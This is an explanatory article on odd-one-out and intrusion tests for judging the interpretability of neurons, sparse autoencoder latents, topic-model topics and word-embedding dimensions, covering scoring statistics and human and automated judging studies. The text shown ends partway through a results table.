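# Odd-one-out tests of whether a neuron or sparse autoencoder latent is interpretable

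## What the test asks and how it is scored

An odd-one-out test measures whether the inputs that activate one part of a neural network look alike to an outside judge. In a trial with images, a researcher picks one unit of an image-recognition network, finds four photographs that activate it strongly, and adds a fifth that does not. The judge, who knows nothing about the unit, sees the five in shuffled order and must pick the one that does not belong. If the four photographs show dogs' heads from different angles and the fifth shows a harbour crane, nearly everyone will pick the crane. If the four show a lampshade, a lizard, a page of sheet music and a car park, the judge can only guess. The researcher repeats this many times for the same unit and calls the unit interpretable if the share of correct picks is high.

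An odd-one-out test scores a unit without an explanation of it. The more common method has a language model write a one-sentence explanation of the unit, then checks how well that explanation predicts when the unit activates. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that the resulting score depends on the explainer's skill as well as the unit's intelligibility, and that the method assumes a unit's meaning fits into a few words.

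### Units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and, in many designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. If a researcher runs a large collection of images through the network and ranks them by this activation, the highest-ranked images are the neuron's top-activating inputs. The same procedure works for anything that gives one number per input, including a channel (one neuron applied at every position of an image, with the results pooled), a direction in activation space (a weighted sum of a layer's neurons) and a latent of a sparse autoencoder (discussed below). "Unit" covers all of these.

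Some neurons are easy to interpret from the inputs that activate them most. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that appears to respond to dogs' heads in any pose. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, or properties of the input, such as the presence of a cat's face. Neuroscientists call the brain's version of this mixed selectivity. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes how to check whether such a neuron is instead detecting a subtle quality that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. A sleekness neuron should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but the neurons that researchers have checked in this way respond only to the cats and the cars.

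The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in small networks trained on synthetic data. Two neurons can represent two features whose directions are at right angles. They can also represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, but these features interfere with each other. An input that contains only the first feature gives a false reading of −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees) along each of the other two directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the false readings rarely add up, and a network can filter them out. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, formally define a representation as being in superposition if it is a linear function of the features and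 some pairs of feature directions are not orthogonal.

Superposition causes polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neuron must take part in more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, and the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two terms as synonyms. For example, if two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), there is no superposition because the directions are orthogonal, but each neuron's activation depends on both features.

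A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It takes a layer's activations $y$ and computes a longer list of numbers, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wy + b)$, where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative values by zero. The entries of $z$ are the latents. The SAE then rebuilds $y$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, one direction per latent. Training minimises

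$$\lVert y - \Theta z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where the columns of $\Theta$ are the directions. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalises large values in $z$ and pushes most of them to zero, so that a few latents account for each input. Other versions drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the largest latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, work with one of these, for a model that predicts protein structure. It turns 384 activation values into 2,048 latents, of which at most 256 are active at a time.

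Researchers hope that each SAE latent represents one feature, where a neuron represents several. How well SAEs achieve this is disputed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines scored 0.87 on an interpretability measure, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A single SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for anyone to inspect by eye, which is the practical reason for wanting a score.

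### The trial in general form

Write $f(x)$ for the activation of a unit on input $x$. A trial consists of $k$ inputs on which $f$ is high and one intruder on which the unit is inactive, in random order. The judge names one of the $k+1$ items. If the judge is right in $c$ of $n$ trials with the same unit, the odd-one-out score of the unit is

$$s = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{with chance level } \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

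Paulo and Belrose use five short texts, four that activate the unit and one intruder, so a guesser would score 0.20. Jedryszek and Crook also use four activating inputs and one intruder, but their inputs are stretches of 33 amino acids. With two activating inputs and one intruder, a guesser would score 0.33. In a two-choice test, where the judge sees reference inputs and picks which of two new inputs also activates the unit, a guesser would score 0.50. Raw scores from tests with different numbers of choices are therefore not comparable.

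The researcher chooses the activating inputs, the intruder and the judge. The activating inputs can be only those that activate the neuron or latent most strongly, or they can span the full range of activation strengths. Paulo and Belrose sort a latent's activating texts by strength into ten equal groups, called activation deciles. They draw the four activating texts for each trial from a single decile and average the results over deciles. Their intruder is a text that activates some other latent but not this one. The judge can be a person or a language model. In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose using a model that predicts how similar two images look to people.

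The chance level holds only if nothing except the content of the items reveals the intruder. In Jedryszek and Crook's test, the judge sees stretches of protein with highlights on the amino acids that activate the latent. The intruder does not activate the latent, so they had to invent its highlights. When they placed these at random, a rule that used only the highlight positions found the intruder in 80% of trials, because every genuine stretch had a highlight at its centre and the intruder usually did not. A judge who noticed this pattern could have given a high score to a latent with no recognisable meaning. When they instead copied the intruder's highlights from a genuine stretch, the same kind of rule found the intruder in 20.4% of trials, almost exactly chance.

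### How many trials a score needs

A score is an estimate from a limited number of trials. If the trials are independent, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} .$$

If the judge picks the intruder in 13 of 20 trials for a unit, the score is 0.65 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 20}$, or about 0.11. Two standard errors either way give a range from 0.44 to 0.86. This result is enough to rule out guessing, since at a chance level of 0.20 a guesser would get 13 or more right about 15 times in a million, but 20 trials are too few to rank units. A second unit with 11 correct picks has a score of 0.55, and the difference of 0.10 is smaller than its standard error of 0.15. Separating true scores of 0.65 and 0.55 by two standard errors would take about 190 trials for each unit.

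Published studies use far fewer trials. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the human judges saw 10 to 20 trials per latent on average, and the language model they were compared with saw 50. Even 50 trials leave a standard error of about 0.07 for a score of 0.65. Jedryszek and Crook ran between 24 and 54 trials per latent, with a median of 42. Extra trials can add less precision than the formula gives if a researcher draws them from a small pool of top-activating inputs, because the same pictures repeat and the trials are no longer independent.

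Averages over many units are much less noisy. For a hundred units with 20 trials each, the noise from the trials falls to about 0.01, although sampling adds further error if the hundred were drawn from thousands. So the test is better suited to comparing two layers or two SAEs than to deciding which of two latents is more interpretable.

Any cut-off for calling a unit interpretable needs similar care. Jedryszek and Crook set theirs at 0.5, a score that a judge guessing at random would reach at most one time in a thousand, even with 24 trials. Of their 141 latents, 17 passed. With a weaker criterion, a score above chance at the 5% significance level, 61 passed, though up to seven could have done so by luck if the judge had been guessing throughout. For most of the 61, the examples probably do have something in common that the judge can sometimes find, but it seems a stretch to call all of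 these latents interpretable.

### The triplet task of cognitive science

Psychologists use "odd-one-out" for a different experiment, the triplet task, in which a participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), a paper on learning from such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The suit and the car are both manufactured, but the task has no intruder or correct answer, so another pairing wouldn't be wrong.

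The best-known data of this kind cover 1,854 everyday objects from the THINGS image database. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) reported an early version with about 1.45 million triplets, roughly 0.13% of all possible triplets of these objects. The collection has since grown to 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 participants, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

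The third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. A tomato and milk go together as food when the third object is a table, but if it is wine, the milk may go with the wine as a drink. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) therefore define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people put them together, across all possible third objects. They then describe each object by a short list of non-negative numbers and adjust the numbers until they predict people's choices. For the human data this gave 68 dimensions, many of them easy to name. Participants also don't have to rate similarity on a numerical scale, which different people would use differently.

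Researchers also give neural networks the triplet task, and this is where confusion with the unit test is most likely. The triplet task studies the judge's sense of similarity, whereas the unit test uses that sense to assess a unit. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for example, compares models by their "triplet accuracy", meaning how often they agree with people's choices. People do not always agree among themselves, so even a perfect model of human similarity would score well short of 100%. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) cites a ceiling of 67.22% on THINGS. In the unit test, the unit's own activations determine the right answer, and the ceiling is 100%.

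The correct answer in an odd-one-out test also depends on context. Klindt and colleagues give the example of apple, orange, and android. If the theme is fruit, android is the intruder, but if it is operating systems or the companies behind them, orange is. They presume that people infer the intended theme from all the items. This is an argument for showing four activating inputs instead of two, since an unintended theme is less likely to fit all four.

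### From a high score to an interpretable unit

A trial directly measures coherence, the degree to which a unit's activating inputs look or read alike to the judge. Issa and colleagues use the term "perceptual consistency". To conclude from coherence that the unit is interpretable, one must infer that the activating inputs share a property the judge can recognise, and that this property is what the unit responds to.

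A score well above chance is good evidence for the first step, as long as no stray cue revealed the intruder, but it is much weaker evidence for the second. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that excite a chosen neuron, the photographs that most activate one unit could mean that it responds to baseballs or to stripes, and those for another unit could mean that it responds to animal faces or to snouts. Both units would probably do well in an odd-one-out test, because a judge who sees four baseballs and a harbour crane would pick the crane under either interpretation.

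Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found two latents in a vision SAE that were active on nearly the same images, and on nearly the same regions within them, although one represented the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The two would get about the same odd-one-out score, and a person looking at the images would give them the same name. To tell them apart, Gu and colleagues had to change each latent's activation and reconstruct the resulting image.

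Olah and colleagues likewise treat images that strongly activate certain neurons as only one of seven arguments that those neurons detect curves. For some of the others, they test the neurons on artificial curves, rotate the images to see when the response fades, and work out from the weights how the neurons detect curves.

How much the second step matters depends on what "interpretable" means. Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, whether or not anyone can say what the latent represents. By that definition, the score comes close to measuring interpretability. But a unit can then count as interpretable even if everyone who looks at it believes it responds to baseballs when it actually responds to stripes.

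## Word intrusion in topic models and word embeddings

The odd-one-out test comes from research on topic models, which find recurring themes in large collections of documents. A topic model learns a fixed number of topics and describes each document as a mixture of them. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. In one topic learned from newspaper articles, the most probable words include "film", "theater" and "director". Because a topic assigns one number to each word, it counts as a unit whose inputs are words.

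Researchers usually judged topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to documents it was not trained on. But many people use topic models to browse or summarise a collection, which only works if the topics make sense to a reader. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) proposed two tasks for testing this with people.

### Word intrusion

In the word intrusion task, a participant sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order. Most people can pick out "apple" from *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, but they can only guess the intruder in *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*.

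Chang and colleagues drew the intruder at random from words with low probability in the tested topic, so that it was unlikely to fit the same theme. They also required it to have high probability in some other topic. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, and without this condition participants could often have spotted the intruder just because it was rare. Paulo and Belrose apply the same idea to SAE latents by using intruder texts that activate a different latent.

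For topic $k$ of model $m$, let $\omega_k^m$ be the intruder and $i_{k,s}^m$ the word that participant $s$ picks. With $S$ participants, the "model precision" is

$$\mathrm{MP}_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two words match and 0 otherwise. This is an odd-one-out score in which each trial has a different judge. The chance level is one in six, or 0.17.

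Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model that make different assumptions about how topics mix within a document. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumptions about the mixtures. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the shares of different topics as nearly independent, while the correlated topic model (CTM) allows some topics to occur together more often than others. Chang and colleagues trained each kind with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and separately on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, which gave 18 models and 1,800 topics. They removed proper nouns because these had required too much encyclopedic knowledge from early participants. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each topic.

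The CTM usually predicted unseen documents best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, for instance, the words in an unseen article ranked 852nd on average out of 15,273 in the CTM's predictions, and 930th in LDA's. But the CTM's topics did worst with the human judges, and LDA's did best in most cases. Across the models, precision tended to fall as held-out likelihood rose.

This is good evidence that a model can predict text well without having topics that people recognise, but weaker evidence that better prediction makes topics less interpretable. Chang and colleagues compared only nine models per collection, and their way of choosing intruders may have put the CTM at a disadvantage. They point out that the CTM's topics are often correlated, so an intruder that is probable in another topic may also be related to the tested one. In that case participants would do badly even if the topic's own words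 belonged together.

A low score can also come from a topic that is mostly coherent. The five most probable words of one LDA topic were *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*, and seven of the eight participants picked "taxis". At most one participant found the true intruder, so the topic scored 0.125 or less, which is below chance. The score alone doesn't distinguish this topic from a random list of words, but the wrong answers do, because people who are guessing don't agree with each other.

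### Topic intrusion

Word intrusion tests whether a topic's words belong together. To test whether the model assigns topics to the right documents, Chang and colleagues designed a separate task, topic intrusion. A participant reads the title and first few sentences of a document and sees four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the topics to which the model gives the largest shares of the document. The participant has to find the fourth, the intruder, which has a low share.

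The score takes into account how badly a wrong answer conflicts with the model. Let $\hat\theta_{d,j}$ be the share of topic $j$ in document $d$ according to the model, $j_*$ the true intruder and $j_s$ the topic that participant $s$ picks. The "topic log odds" is

$$\mathrm{TLO}_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \left(\log\hat\theta_{d,j_*} - \log\hat\theta_{d,j_s}\right).$$

A correct pick contributes zero, the best possible value. If the intruder has a share of 0.01, wrongly picking a topic with a share of 0.05 contributes −1.6, and wrongly picking one with a share of 0.40 contributes −3.7. The Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", which is about a dance, scored well. "Book" scored badly, probably because it touches on history, science and commerce, and people did not divide it up as the model had. The CTM again did worse than LDA and pLSI.

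Klindt and colleagues suggest how the two tasks might apply to neural networks. Word intrusion tests whether a unit responds only to inputs with a certain property (specificity), and topic intrusion might test whether it responds to all such inputs (sensitivity). A unit that responds to a tenth of all dogs' heads and nothing else could get a perfect odd-one-out score, because every trial would show the judge dogs' heads that activate it.

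Neither task checks whether two topics differ from each other. If a model learns nearly the same topic twice, both copies can score well on word intrusion. To address this, *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) proposes a word mixing task, in which people see a set of words that comes either from one topic or from two easily confused topics.

### Single dimensions of word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often 300, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Each position in the list, or dimension, is a unit, and its top-activating inputs are the words with the highest values there. In ordinary embeddings such as GloVe and word2vec, these words usually have little in common. For example, *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) shows a word2vec dimension whose top words include *leukemia, enterprises, wingspan* and *booker*.

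They trained a sparse autoencoder to convert ordinary 300-dimensional word embeddings into 1,000-dimensional ones, in which most values are zero for any given word. Instead of the penalty on large values described earlier, they used one penalty that limits each dimension's average activation and another that pushes every value towards 0 or 1.

They then ran a word intrusion test on 300 dimensions of each embedding. Each trial showed a dimension's top four words and one intruder, a word ranked in the bottom half of that dimension and the top tenth of another, so chance accuracy was 20%. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. They ran the same test on embeddings from an earlier method, sparse overcomplete word vectors.

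| Starting embedding | Ordinary | Earlier sparse method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

With 300 questions, the standard error at chance is about 2.3 percentage points. Ordinary GloVe's score is hard to distinguish from guessing, and word2vec's is only slightly better. SPINE's advantage is far too large to be noise, but the comparison somewhat favored it, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE's settings on an automatic measure of coherence and ran the earlier method with its recommended settings.

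At least two of the three workers chose the same word in 76% of the questions about ordinary GloVe embeddings. The majority answer was right in only 23% of the questions, so a majority agreed on a wrong word in at least 53%, compared with about 42% if everyone had guessed. As with "taxis", one of a unit's own top words can look more out of place than the intruder.

Earlier studies had also found that sparse embeddings do better at word intrusion. Klindt and colleagues report that scores rose from 46% with ordinary embeddings to 92% with sparse ones in a 2012 study, and from 57% to 71% in a 2015 study. Ordinary embeddings scored anywhere from 23% to 57% across studies, so a score from one study can't be used to judge a score from another. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes word intrusion as the de facto way to evaluate the interpretability of dimensions,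 and finds that SPINE and a newer method do about equally well.

An embedding can contain information about word meaning even if its individual dimensions score low. Subramanian and colleagues note that words with similar meanings lie close together in GloVe and word2vec. But the meanings don't correspond to single dimensions, much as a network's features need not correspond to single neurons.

### From words to image concepts

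Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) adapted the test to images in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Their method cuts pictures of one class, such as police vans, into segments of several sizes. It then groups the segments that a vision network represents similarly and drops the outliers from each group. The segments left in each group form a "concept", such as tyres.

About 30 participants each answered 15 questions on these concepts and 15 on hand-labelled ones. In each question, they had to pick the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time for the automatic concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones. Both scores are too close to the maximum to show which kind is more coherent, and high scores are unsurprising because the method has already removed the segments that don't fit. The test in *CRAFT* (2022) is harder because the intruder comes from the same class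 as the other images and differs only in concept.

Ghorbani and colleagues also asked participants to describe groups of segments in one word. On average, only 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People can evidently see that images belong together without agreeing on what they have in common.

### Replacing the human judge

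Human judges are slow and expensive, so Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, automated word intrusion. For each of the six words in a trial, they measured how often it occurs near the other five in a large collection of text. One of their measures was pointwise mutual information (PMI),

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \log\frac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)},$$

where $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the probability that the two words occur together. A pair contributes zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and more if they attract each other. A ranking algorithm then learned to pick the intruder from several such measures. It needed no human labels, because the researchers had inserted the intruders and knew the answers.

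On the topics from Chang and colleagues' study, the automatic judge's average scores for whole models correlated strongly with human scores, at 0.95 for Wikipedia and 0.91 for the news articles when the reference text came from the same source. Each figure is based on only nine models. For individual topics, the correlation was between 0.55 and 0.65, compared with about 0.75 between two randomly chosen groups of people. A judge of this quality could help a researcher choose between models, but it would be a poor guide to which topics in a model are interpretable.

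Lau and colleagues also asked people to rate the same topics directly on a three-point scale, without an intruder. For individual topics, the ratings and the human intrusion scores correlated at only about 0.65. Some topics got high ratings but low intrusion scores because the random intruder happened to fit the topic. For example, "village" was the intruder among *census, ethnic, female, male* and *population*.

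In the opposite and more troubling case, judges can find the intruder every time even though the remaining items share no recognisable theme. For example, everyone found the intruder in *choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist*, although people had rated the topic as incoherent. The intruder was presumably "unionist", which stands out because it is specific and the other words are vague. A researcher could catch this by testing the same unit with several intruders, or by asking judges what the other items have in common.

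Lau and colleagues also tested a simpler automatic measure that needs no intruder. It averages a normalised form of PMI (NPMI) over all pairs of a topic's top words:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}.$$

This measure closely tracked people's ratings of whole models, and the field adopted it. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models. All claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had checked this systematically with people. The papers relied on automatic measures that researchers had validated only on older kinds of topic model.

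Hoyle and colleagues therefore compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They calculated that a reliable comparison needs at least 15 judges per topic, nearly twice as many as Chang and colleagues had used. D-VAE clearly scored best on NPMI. The human scores were much closer together, with average word intrusion scores between 0.7 and 0.8. D-VAE did better at word intrusion, but LDA got better ratings.

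To see how often this error occurs, they repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Between 31% and 48% of the significant differences that NPMI found did not appear in the human scores, depending on the data and the human task. Even the best automatic measure was wrong in about a fifth of cases. The same risk exists whenever a researcher validates an automatic judge on one kind of unit and then uses it on another.

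Part of the disagreement arose because the human judges did not know some of the words. D-VAE tends to produce topics of specialised words, and participants said they knew the words only 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. D-VAE's scores rose when Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from participants who did not know the words, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

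People can also miss a topic's theme when its words are familiar. One topic from the *New York Times* included *bedroom, bath, taxes, market, broker* and *weeks*, and only 23% of participants found the intruder. The words come from the newspaper's property listings, and someone who knew this would probably have seen the theme at once. A low score may therefore mean that the judge doesn't know the material well enough. The best judge for a specialised unit is someone who works with the kind of data it responds to.

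## Human observers and the units of vision models

People can compare everyday photographs without special knowledge, so the units of vision models are convenient to test with ordinary observers. Most human studies of these units have used the two-choice test instead of odd-one-out trials.

### The two-choice test step by step

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to find out whether synthetic images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible help people understand that unit. The units were channels of InceptionV1, and the photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. For each photograph, they averaged a channel's activation over all positions.

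Each trial draws on 50,000 photographs ranked by how strongly they activate the channel. The participant sees nine reference photographs from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen and nine from the bottom on the other. Between them are two new photographs, the queries, one from each end of the ranking. The participant clicks on the query that seems to belong with the strongly activating references, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. In trials with synthetic references, generated images replace the 18 reference photographs, but the queries are still photographs. The channel's score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing would give 0.50.

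Borowski and colleagues divided the top 200 photographs into ten groups of 20 by rank and gave each participant one photograph from every group, nine as references and one as a query. This kept the score from depending heavily on a few photographs that everyone saw. It also meant that everyone's images covered about the same range of activations, whereas with a random selection some participants would have got weaker examples than others. They did the same at the bottom of the ranking. Because of a coding error, they actually used only 110 photographs from each end, and the strongly activating query always came from ranks 91 to 110. Even rank 110 is within the top 0.3% of the 50,000 photographs. They deliberately used such extreme examples to find out how well people could do under the best conditions.

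### Photographs and synthetic images as references

In the first experiment, ten people who were familiar with this kind of network judged 45 channels in a darkened laboratory. Borowski and colleagues had picked 36 at random and nine because they looked interpretable. Participants were right in 92% (±2 points) of trials with photographs as references and 82% (±4 points) with synthetic images, where the margins are two standard errors. Without references, they scored close to 50%, so they could not work out the answer from the queries alone.

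The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 channels, and the gap was wider. Participants scored 91% with photographs as references and 72% with synthetic images. When they saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. The 13 participants without experience of neural networks did about as well as the ten experts.

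Photographs may have had an advantage because the queries were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. Their result supports showing the judge real inputs instead of generated ones, as odd-one-out tests usually do.

Borowski and colleagues looked for what made some channels hard, although they had only ten answers per channel for each type of reference. The references for hard channels often varied widely, or shared something that didn't match any common human concept. Sometimes the decisive feature was tiny, such as an eye. In other cases, a query had something in common with both sets of references. The researchers also report that they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't explain how participants had done it.

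Top-activating photographs can leave it unclear whether a unit responds to baseballs or to stripes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthetic images resolve this. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square. They positioned the square to leave the activation as high as possible in one copy and as low as possible in the other. Participants saw nine strongly activating reference images and had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

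Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants. Average accuracy was between 66% and 68% when the references were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Without references it was 60%, presumably because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. The references added only six to eight percentage points, and synthetic images had no clear advantage over the other types.

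In the original two-choice test, people had scored 92% with photographs from the same network. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty. But the low accuracy with covered images suggests that people can see which images belong together without knowing which part of each image the unit responds to.

### Nine networks of different sizes

Larger vision models trained on more data could be expected to have more interpretable units, because a model with more units has less need to represent features in superposition, and models trained on more data tend to make more human-like decisions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.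 Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

Mechanical Turk workers judged 84 randomly chosen units from each network, giving 30 answers per unit for each type of reference. Each worker did 40 trials, plus practice trials and a few obvious ones as attention checks. The strongly activating queries ranked just below the references in activation. The study covered 767 units and produced 76,000 answers that passed the quality checks.

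With photographs as references, observers were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Observers did worse on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Networks that classified images more accurately weren't easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel designed the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant, so scale could still have a smaller effect.

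Scores varied much more between units of the same network than between networks. Layer depth predicted a unit's score well only in the two networks trained on 400 million images, where units in later layers scored higher. Units that respond to few images did not reliably score higher, and neither did units whose activation is concentrated in one part of the image.

The score of 80% also depends on using extreme queries. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations, keeping the references the same. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where people with synthetic references were close to guessing. Units that were easy with extreme queries did not reliably stay easy with weaker ones. The activations of the units they inspected formed one smooth distribution without a second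 peak. This gives no sign that weaker activations come from a separate kind of response that the references don't illustrate, which could have explained the drop.

An odd-one-out test that uses only top-activating inputs has the same limitation. This is a good reason to sample from all activation deciles, as Paulo and Belrose do.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human observers would cost about $25,000. Because of this cost, later versions of the two-choice test replace the observer with an image-similarity model.

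### When the two formats disagree

A two-choice test measures whether an observer can generalise from labelled examples to a new image, while an odd-one-out test measures whether an observer can recognise what most of a set of images have in common without being told which ones belong. Both tests are easy for a unit that responds only to dogs' heads, but their results can differ for other units.

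The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars could get a high two-choice score and a low odd-one-out score. In a two-choice trial, the nine strongly activating references will usually include both cats and cars, so if the query shows a car, the observer can match it to the cars and ignore the cats. If cats and cars are equally common among the references, all nine would be cats in only about one trial in 500. In an odd-one-out trial, the judge might see three cats, a car and a harbour crane, and the car would look as much like an intruder as the crane.

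The weakly activating references can also inflate the two-choice score, because an observer can use them to choose correctly without understanding the unit. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they chose by elimination when one query clearly belonged with the weakly activating images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) shows a trial in which the unit clearly does not detect corn, but it is hard to say what it does detect.

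They measured how much elimination helps by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. If participants relied on the references, they should have scored 50%, the chance level. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

Colin and colleagues argue that this reverses an earlier ranking. In the nine-network study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer about 26. The two are practically equal if each gain is instead divided by the maximum possible gain over the baseline. ResNet-50 achieved 58% of a possible 40 points, and the transformer 57% of a possible 46.4. The control shows that raw scores from different networks are not safely comparable, but it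 doesn't establish which network is more interpretable.

A unit can also do well on odd-one-out trials and badly on two-choice trials. One example is a unit that responds to stripes but whose top-activating images all show baseballs. If the queries in a two-choice trial are a striped shirt and a plain white ball, most observers will probably choose the ball and be wrong. Queries with weaker activations can have a similar effect, because they may lack whatever makes the top images look alike.

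### Neurons against dictionary directions

The human studies described so far tested individual channels or neurons. If a network represents features in superposition, other directions in activation space should be easier to interpret. Dictionary learning methods, including SAEs, look for such directions. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared these directions with neurons in three experiments with human observers.

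They define interpretability as "visual coherence", meaning that people can recognise a common pattern in a unit's top-activating images and generalise it to new images. They measure it with a two-choice test, so their scores reflect generalisation as well as the kind of coherence that odd-one-out tests measure.

To find the directions, they used CRAFT, a method based on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), instead of an SAE. Let $A$ be a table of a layer's activations with one row per image and one column per neuron. NMF approximates it by the product of two smaller tables,

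$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \lVert A - Z D^{\top} \rVert_F ,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $Z$ records how strongly each direction is present in each image, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the summed squared errors. Neither table may contain negative values. This suits layers that replace negative activations with zero, whereas an SAE can learn directions with negative entries that such a layer can never produce.

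Colin and colleagues started with 80 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They matched the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest. They also tested whether the network's decisions depended on the directions at least as much as on the neurons. They found no significant difference in ResNet50, and the directions mattered slightly more in VGG16.

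Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks (133 in Experiment I, 130 in II and 129 in III). Each participant saw either neurons or directions, in 40 trials with nine references on each side.

Experiment I followed the earlier protocol on ResNet50. In that protocol, observers can often solve a trial by sorting the images into familiar categories. If a neuron responds to fish scales, its strongly activating references will include fish and its weakly activating ones might include dogs, so an observer can pick the query with a fish without noticing the scales. For Experiment II, Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating references from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, and used broader categories when they found too few. Experiment III repeated this version on VGG16.

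| Experiment | Network | Matched categories | Neurons | Directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.4 | 4.7 points |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 85.1% ± 1.4 | 8.9 points |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% ± 1.6 | 81.5% ± 1.5 | 4.4 points |

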